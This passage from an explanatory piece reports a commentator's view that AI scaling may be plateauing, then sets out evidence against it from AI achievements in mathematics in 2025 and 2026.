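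According to Summify, Altraide said that scaling, the practice of improving models by adding data and computing power, might be reaching its limits. He pointed to Project Orion, an OpenAI effort that failed to outperform GPT-4, as a sign of this. He also cited an article by Cade Metz, the reporter who broke the news of Hinton's resignation, for the view that AGI might be out of reach for now. If that were right, the danger Hinton described would be further away. But Altraide said that new methods might restart progress, and a delay would help only if people used it to work out how to control AI.

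The case for a plateau soon weakened. AI models had already solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point for AI in mathematics. IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play* recounts how an Anthropic employee used Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial functions open since 1939. Fortune's 2026 headline on the reaction was *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes another test, in which 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten difficult problems, and seven of the ten received a passing grade across four AI systems. Success in mathematics doesn't prove that AI can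 do most paid jobs, but it is strong evidence against the idea that progress had stalled. Altraide noticed at least some of this, since Summify lists a 23-minute video of his titled "AI Keeps Pissing Off Mathematicians".
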